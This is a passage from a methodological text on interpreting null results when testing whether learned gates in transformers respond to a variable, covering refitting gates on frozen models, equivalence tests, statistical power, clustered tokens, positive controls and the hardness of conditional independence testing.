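The preference was also shrinking when training stopped, and in the deepest of the three memory layers, Engram-Nine's gate favoured rare phrases instead. Chen and colleagues found that the gate in the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash favoured rare phrases in every layer and for every phrase length and type of text they measured, with rank correlations from −0.02 to −0.63. Lin's result may therefore be specific to a small model early in training, though the two models differ in many other ways.

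Sometimes a model does better when its memory gate ignores what the memory contains. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models with Engram-style memories whose gates almost closed, averaging between 0.0001 and 0.0031 after pretraining. According to the report, the first two layers already combined neighbouring tokens, so the noisy lookup did more harm than good. Refitting such gates with everything else frozen would probably leave them closed. But that wouldn't show that a memory can't help, because a nearly closed gate also weakens the gradient that trains the memory. The stored vectors may be useless partly because the gate closed before they could improve.

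### When the rest of the model adapts to the gate

A frozen refit tests what a gate can do with one particular set of weights in the rest of the model. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, shows how much this matters. The experiments used a 31-million-parameter transformer with a gate that scores each pair of tokens and scales the attention between them. The table gives perplexity for learned gates and for fixed random gates, averaged over three seeds. Without a gate, perplexity was 37.32.

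| Training | Learned gate | Random gate |
|---|---|---|
| Model and gate together | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| Gate only, on a frozen model trained without one | 37.29 | 46.86 |

When the model and gate trained together for 50,000 steps, learning the gate barely helped. On the frozen model, a gate of the same form came within 0.04 of its final perplexity after 500 steps. The gate's form therefore can't explain the poor result of joint training. Joint training could in principle have reached the frozen model's weights and the fitted gate, but it didn't.

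The refit is weaker evidence that the gate learned to select useful tokens. This gate doesn't have to block anything, and its perplexity almost equals that of the model without a gate, so it may have learned mainly not to interfere. In a separate, more convincing experiment, Aquino-Michaels trained the gate to imitate the frozen model's attention, then kept only its 64 highest-scoring tokens for each position. Perplexity was 48.83. Even a perfect selection of the 64 tokens with the most attention gives 46.00, so the gate came fairly close.

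Aquino-Michaels proposes that the rest of the model adapts to whatever the gate does, leaving little for a better gate to improve, and calls this routing absorption. An experiment on the larger Qwen3-1.7B supports this. With the attention layers frozen, perplexity was 10.7 with learned gates and 42.3 with random ones. Training eight of the 28 attention layers as well cut perplexity to 17.4 with random gates, while it stayed near 10.5 with learned gates.

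The small model's results fit this explanation less well. If the model had adapted to its random gate, it should have done better than a model that had never trained with one, but its perplexity was worse (49.83 against 46.86). The gap between learned and random gates closed mainly because the learned gates did much worse under joint training. Absorption may still contribute, but joint training must also have harmed the model in some other way.

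A refit can also fail because the rest of the model has adapted to the original gate. Aquino-Michaels trained new gates to predict which tokens received the most attention, one for the model trained without a gate and one for the model trained with a gate. The new gates were about equally accurate, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.84 and 0.80. But keeping only the tokens they selected gave a perplexity of 48.6 in the first model and 601.6 in the second. The second model had adapted to a gate that scaled attention smoothly, and it broke down when a new gate cut off most tokens completely. A refitted gate should therefore act on the signal the same way as the original.

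### Halting gates in looped transformers

In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) used refitting to test whether a weak gate or the rest of the model was at fault. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and a halting gate determines when to stop. Here C is whether further loops would improve the answer. In the usual training method, the gate's stopping probabilities also weight the loss after each loop, so the gate shapes the hidden states that it later evaluates.

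The researchers trained models of up to six loops on arithmetic problems with at most ten operations. Some models learned a gate in the usual way. Others had fixed loss weights and no gate, so the researchers applied a simple rule after training, such as stopping once the top answer was far enough ahead of the second. In one comparison, a fixed-weight model reached 100% accuracy with an average of 1.26 loops, while a model with a learned gate reached 75.4% with 1.59. Running all six loops raised the gated model's accuracy only to 76.1%, so stopping too early explains very few of its errors.

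That was not the best gated model. Across three seeds, the best linear gates trained with the same target distribution needed an average of 2.80 loops to reach 95% accuracy, and gates with a hidden layer needed 3.58, compared with 1.38 for the fixed-weight models.

Popescu and colleagues then froze both kinds of model and fitted new gates. On the fixed-weight models, the new gates came close to the accuracy of running all six loops while using far fewer, which shows that gates of this form can learn when to stop. On the jointly trained models, new gates did no better than the originals, even with a hidden layer, so the main limitation was in the hidden states that joint training had produced.

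A researcher who refitted the gate only on the jointly trained model might have concluded that the gate's form was too weak or that C was useless. Refitting the same form of gate on a model trained without a gate helps rule out both explanations. The original model is still the right one to freeze for testing whether it would benefit from a different gate.

The difference was much smaller in Ouro, a family of released looped language models. Their training already included a stage that refitted the gate with the rest of the model frozen. Popescu and colleagues compared the gates of the 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter versions with simple stopping rules on six benchmarks. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, but it did both in only three. Many of the accuracy differences were below one percentage point, and each came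 from a single run.

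## What a null result establishes

When changing C produces no statistically significant change in the gate, a researcher can conclude that the gate ignores C only if the test had enough power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. At 80% power, the test misses such an effect one time in five, and at lower power it misses more often.

This mistake is common in published research. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) re-examined 15 null results from a project that repeated cancer biology experiments. The project had counted a replication as successful if neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect, and 11 of the 15 passed. But in only four cases did both studies rule out an effect larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit. The other 11 were inconclusive. The project's rule also favors poor experiments,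 because almost any replication will pass if it is small enough. Large samples of gate values are much easier to collect than large samples of laboratory data, but thousands of tokens can contain surprisingly few independent observations.

### Testing whether an effect is small

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher sets a margin ε and tries to reject the hypothesis that the effect is at least that large. Let D be the true average difference in the gate between the two values of C, D̂ its estimate and SE the standard error. The two one-sided tests procedure tests the hypothesis D ≥ ε and the hypothesis D ≤ −ε, each at the 5% level. It rejects both if

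(ε − D̂)/SE > 1.645 and (D̂ + ε)/SE > 1.645

This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval, D̂ ± 1.645 SE, lies entirely between −ε and ε.

The minimum detectable effect describes a test's design rather than its result. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors (SE) from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 SE beyond it, so the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 2.8 SE. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that a smaller estimate can still be significant, because it only has to exceed 1.96 SE.

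Suppose the margin is 0.005 in gate value, and two tests give these results:

| | Precise test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated difference | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Standard error | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| p-value for "no difference" | 0.046 | 0.62 |
| 90% confidence interval | 0.0004 to 0.0036 | −0.023 to 0.043 |
| Minimum detectable effect | 0.0028 | 0.056 |

The precise test finds a significant difference, but the whole interval lies within the margin. The gate responds to C, but by too little on average to matter. The noisy test finds no significant difference, but it is inconclusive because its interval includes changes several times the margin in both directions. It could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.056, which is 11 times the margin. For an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when the true difference is zero, the standard error would have to fall to about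 0.0017, which would take roughly 137 times as many independent observations.

A researcher can estimate the sample size in advance. The World Bank blog post *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the formula

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(1/N₀ + 1/N₁)

where SD is the standard deviation of the outcome and N₀ and N₁ are the sizes of the two groups. If the gate's standard deviation is 0.04, detecting a difference of 0.005 takes about 1,000 independent observations for each value of C. If C is true for only one phonebook entry in 150, it takes about 500 relevant entries and 75,000 irrelevant ones. Matched pairs usually need fewer, because the differences within pairs vary less than the gate values themselves.

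These calculations concern the average difference, which is zero for the gate σ(2tc) even though it always responds to c. Counting the matched pairs in which the gate changes by more than ε gives a stronger guarantee. The gate is deterministic, so each pair shows exactly how much it changed, and the only uncertainty is about untested pairs. If the count is zero in 300 independent pairs, then with 95% confidence the gate changes by more than ε in fewer than 1% of pairs in the population they came from.

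### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the largest change in the gate that has a negligible effect on the model's output. The researcher can estimate it by replaying the recorded gate values with a small shift up or down at the tokens of interest. Suppose a shift of 0.02 raises the loss on the answer by 0.032 nats, and the researcher considers a rise of 0.002 negligible. If the loss rises with the square of the shift, the margin is 0.02 × √(0.002/0.032) = 0.005. Replaying the values with a shift of 0.005 would check that assumption.

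The researcher should measure the loss only on the tokens that depend on C. The researcher should also decide, before seeing the results, how large a rise in loss is negligible, as in the FeatureGate audit, where the limit was 0.002 nats.

### Margins taken from the data

Some researchers report the smallest margin their data would pass instead of choosing one. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether language models could report that an experimenter had altered their internal activity. The main analysis covered 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, with one run in each pair altered. The models' yes-or-no answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The smallest margin at which both one-sided tests would reject is the AUC's distance from 0.5 plus 1.645 standard errors, which Ferrara calculated as 0.0015.

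Reporting a margin of 0.0015 is much more informative than reporting no significant difference, but the margin applies only to the yes-or-no answers. It implies a standard error of about 0.0005. Random answers to the same number of pairs would have given a standard error of about 0.0033, so the models' answers can rarely have differed between the two runs. One of the two models gave the same answer every time, yet the confidence it reported distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.647. Similarly, C could change the weights a router gives to experts without ever changing which experts it selects. Foo and Chang's forget gates also looked unresponsive or highly responsive depending on how the researchers read them.

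The procedure always produces some margin, however poor the data are. For the noisy test above, it would be 0.043. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, therefore call such a figure an exclusion bound. The data rule out effects larger than the bound, but they don't establish that smaller effects are negligible. Zhang and Yang compared how old and new versions of language models score research proposals, and reported an exclusion bound and a minimum detectable effect for each null result. In one replication on 33 proposals, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations, the bound was 0.43 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.59. They say such a result should count as inconclusive, although they list it as a null elsewhere in the paper.

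A researcher can report the exclusion bound along with the verdict for a margin set in advance, so that readers who would have chosen a different margin can draw their own conclusions.

### Tokens from one prompt are not independent

The standard error depends on how many independent observations there are, and tokens from the same prompt tend to have similar gate values. If each prompt supplies m tokens and the correlation between tokens in a prompt is ρ, then n tokens are worth only about

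n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 prompts of 200 tokens each and ρ = 0.1, the 20,000 tokens are worth about 960. A standard error that treats them as independent is too small by a factor of 4.6. If the standard error of 0.001 in the precise test came from such a calculation, the correct interval would run from −0.0055 to 0.0095, and the test would no longer support the claim that the difference is within the margin.

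The usual remedy is to average within each prompt and resample whole prompts when estimating uncertainty. Prompts that paraphrase the same question should count as one unit. Nadaf (2026) applied this rule to 5,200 generated answers in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* and found only eight units.

In Nadaf's procedure for null results, the researcher fixes a band of ±0.4 standard deviations before the experiment and claims a "bounded absence" only if the 95% interval lies inside it. A non-significant result can rule out only effects above the design's minimum detectable effect. One test of whether an edit to a model's weights was selective had an interval from −0.334 to 0.139 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.335, so the result qualified as a bounded absence.

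But the 195 items in that calculation came from only 75 prompts. If items from the same prompt were completely redundant, the interval would be wider by a factor of √(195/75) ≈ 1.6. It would run from about −0.48 to 0.28, extending outside the band, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.54. The true correction is probably smaller, but Nadaf accepts that the bound may not hold and keeps only the weaker claim that the test found no significant effect. So setting the margin in advance doesn't protect a result from an error in counting observations.

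### Positive controls

A positive control can reveal errors that a power calculation can't, such as code that recorded the wrong gate or a rewritten prompt that failed to change C inside the model. The researcher already knows that the control's effect is there, so failing to detect it points to a problem with the experiment. A power calculation assumes that the experiment works as intended.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much detection can vary between similar settings. The researchers studied features (directions in a language model's internal activity) that were unusually active just before a particular word or word piece. They tested whether removing a feature harmed the prediction of that word more than other predictions. As a positive control, they removed the direction along which the model's score for the word rises fastest.

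| Model and layer | Controls detected | Controls with the wrong sign | Ordinary features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |

Removing the control direction in the setting with the 7% result usually harmed the chosen word less than other words. The control didn't have its intended effect, so the test had little to detect, and the 7% is weak evidence that the test was nearly useless. The test did pick out ordinary features, since 42% of them passed, compared with 2% of comparison features matched for activity. The researchers relied on the control only in the two Pythia-160M settings. At layer 4 of that model, every control had the right sign but the test still missed about a fifth of them, so it may also have missed real effects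 among the ordinary features that failed there.

A positive control also kept the same researchers from drawing a false conclusion. They used a small language model to label reasoning traces, and the labels did not distinguish real traces from scrambled ones. But the labels also did not distinguish a control made by joining two separate solutions to the same problem (AUC 0.39). The researchers therefore attributed the null result to their labelling model and drew no conclusion about the traces.

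The size of the effect in the control matters as well. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report alterations, and it was right on all 200 test trials. This shows that the procedure worked, but not that it would have detected a weak effect.

For a gate, a researcher can plant a dependence on C of any chosen size. The simplest way is to add a term to the score before the sigmoid:

g = σ(w·h + b + uC)

Near g = 0.30, the sigmoid's slope is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so u = 0.024 raises the gate by about 0.005 when C changes from 0 to 1. The researcher then runs the whole analysis on many fresh samples of prompts. If the total effect equals the margin, the equivalence test should classify the gate as blind in at most about 5% of samples. The ordinary test should detect an effect equal to the minimum detectable effect in about 80% of samples. Planting effects in both directions helps because a planted rise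 could cancel a fall that was already there.

This version uses the researcher's own label, so it would work even if C never reached the gate. A stricter version changes the weights:

w′ = w + λδ/‖δ‖²

Here δ is the contrast direction, computed from the gate's inputs. Since w′·δ = w·δ + λ, changing C now shifts the average score by an extra λ, but only through h. If the test detects the added term but misses a weight change meant to have the same effect, the test prompts probably change C inside the model less than the prompts used to estimate δ.

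### When the fixed factor is continuous

A constancy test holds a factor Z fixed. When Z is continuous, like a word's frequency, there is a mathematical limit on what any test can do with naturally occurring data.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that conditional independence is untestable without further assumptions. If a test's false-positive rate is at most α for every continuous distribution in which g is independent of C given Z, then the test rejects independence with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which g depends on C given Z. A test that ignored the data and rejected at random with probability α would do at least as well.

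A version of the theorem in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires only that no single value of Z has positive probability. Its proof relies on resampling. Suppose the gate does depend on C. Draw a billion observations, then pick 1,000 of them at random. Every observation in the pool has a different Z, so within the pool Z alone determines both C and g, which makes them conditionally independent given Z. The test can therefore reject at most 5% of the time on samples from such pools. But 1,000 draws from a billion contain a repeat only about 0.05% of the time, so these samples are practically indistinguishable from fresh samples of the original distribution. The test therefore can't reject much more than 5% of the time on fresh samples, and a larger pool shrinks the remaining gap toward zero.

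For a gate, this means that an apparent response to C could always be an extremely intricate response to word frequency that happens to follow C. Few people would expect a trained gate to behave like that, so it is reasonable to assume that the gate and C both vary smoothly with frequency. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) shows that tests which divide Z into bins can work under such assumptions, and how strong a dependence must be for a test to detect it. The tests in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, described earlier, also rely on smoothness.

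Bins that are too wide can hide a real response as well as create a false one. Suppose the gate falls by 0.01 for each unit of log frequency, and within each bin the tokens with C true are half a unit more frequent on average. That lowers their gate values by 0.005, which would cancel a real increase of 0.005 in response to C. If halving the width of the bins changes the estimate noticeably, they were too wide.

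The smoothness assumption is sometimes unnecessary. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) notes that valid tests with useful power exist when Z is discrete, or when the researcher knows the true averages of both variables at each value of Z. Random assignment provides similar knowledge, because a researcher who writes both versions of each prompt and assigns C by a coin flip knows exactly how C depends on Z. The researcher can then reassign the labels by the same rule to get a valid test.

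Another option is to relax the requirement on false positives. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, asks only that the false-positive rate for each distribution eventually settle at or below α as the sample grows. Sutherland constructs a test of this kind that detects any dependence above a chosen strength, given enough data. But every such test still has almost no power against some dependent distributions, even with unlimited data. A report of a null result from ordinary text with a continuous Z should therefore state the smoothness it assumes.

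### Other explanations for a null result

Even a precise test can give a null result when the gate is able to respond to C. For example, C may have hardly varied, either because it was true in few of the prompts or because the rewriting changed C in the text without changing the model's representation of it. To check the second possibility, the researcher can probe for C in the gate's input on the same prompts.

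The probe needs enough data too. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's loss on each token would be higher than its confidence suggested. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the signal stayed near the detection limit until the training data exceeded 450 to 600 tokens per dimension of the hidden state, or roughly 400,000 to 540,000 tokens. With less data, probes trained from different random seeds agreed closely but all underestimated the signal. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a probe has had enough data. A better check is to keep adding data until the score stops rising.

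The researcher's label may also differ from the variable that the model represents. Suppose people label passages as relevant or irrelevant, and the model's estimate matches the label for 75% of passages of each kind. If the gate responds only to the model's estimate, the measured difference is half the true one (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5). A response of 0.008 would then appear as 0.004 and fall within a margin of 0.005. Repeating the analysis with a probe's prediction in place of the label can reveal this problem. In the phonebook task, the researcher could also separately analyze the prompts that the model answered correctly, because it is more likely to have identified the right entry in those.

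A gate's response to C can also be hidden by saturation, which occurs when the gate's score lies where the sigmoid is nearly flat. The researcher should therefore test the score before the sigmoid and look for inputs on which the gate is partly open. If only the score responds, the gate's weights do not ignore C, even though its output shows no response on the tested inputs.

Zhang and Yang found a similar problem in a language model used as a judge. The newer version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of proposals the same score. But when asked to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so it could still tell them apart. Rewording the scoring instructions raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the older version. Trying other wordings is an easy way to check whether a gate is stuck only on one kind of prompt.

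The test may also have examined the wrong layer. A gate near the input may run before the model has computed C, as with Engram's gates at layer 2. The researcher can find where C becomes decodable from the gates' inputs and test every gate from there on. To claim that all the gates ignore C, each must pass its own equivalence test. The tests don't need a correction for multiple testing, but they do need a larger sample. If every gate ignores C and each of 40 independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all 40 pass is about 0.01%. For an 80% chance that all pass, each test needs a 99.4% chance.

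### A gate that had not learned to close

A small or briefly trained model may not have learned the behaviour being tested. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to often puts most of its weight on the first token. Qiu and colleagues found that a gate on the output of attention cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) tried to reproduce this effect in models of about one million parameters trained for 1,500 steps, and the share fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%.

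They call this comparison inconclusive because the three ungated models, which differed only in their random seeds, had shares of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. For a claim about an architecture, each training run is one independent observation, and there were only three runs of each kind. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 15 percentage points and a minimum detectable effect of about 43 points. The ungated models' average share was only 31.6%, so even a gate that reduced it to zero might not have produced a significant result.

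The effect may have been small because the gate still let most of the signal through. Its average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the gate had not learned to close. This is plausible, but the two models also differed in size, data and task, so longer training alone might not have closed it.

One useful check before testing a small model for blindness is whether it can do the task that requires C. Two other models in the same study, which replaced most of the attention layers with recurrent ones, recalled the right answer about 6% of the time, below the 8.3% expected from random guessing, so Rizwan and colleagues draw no conclusions about how those models use context.

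Another check is whether training creates a problem for the gate to correct. When the researchers trained the ungated model only on the final answer, rather than on every token, the first token's share was just 4.9%, so a gate in that model would have had little to correct.

If the model passes both checks, the researcher can compare the gate's distribution at several points in training to see whether it is still changing. If it is, a null result applies only to the tested checkpoint's stage of training, and the researcher should repeat the test on a later checkpoint or a larger released model.
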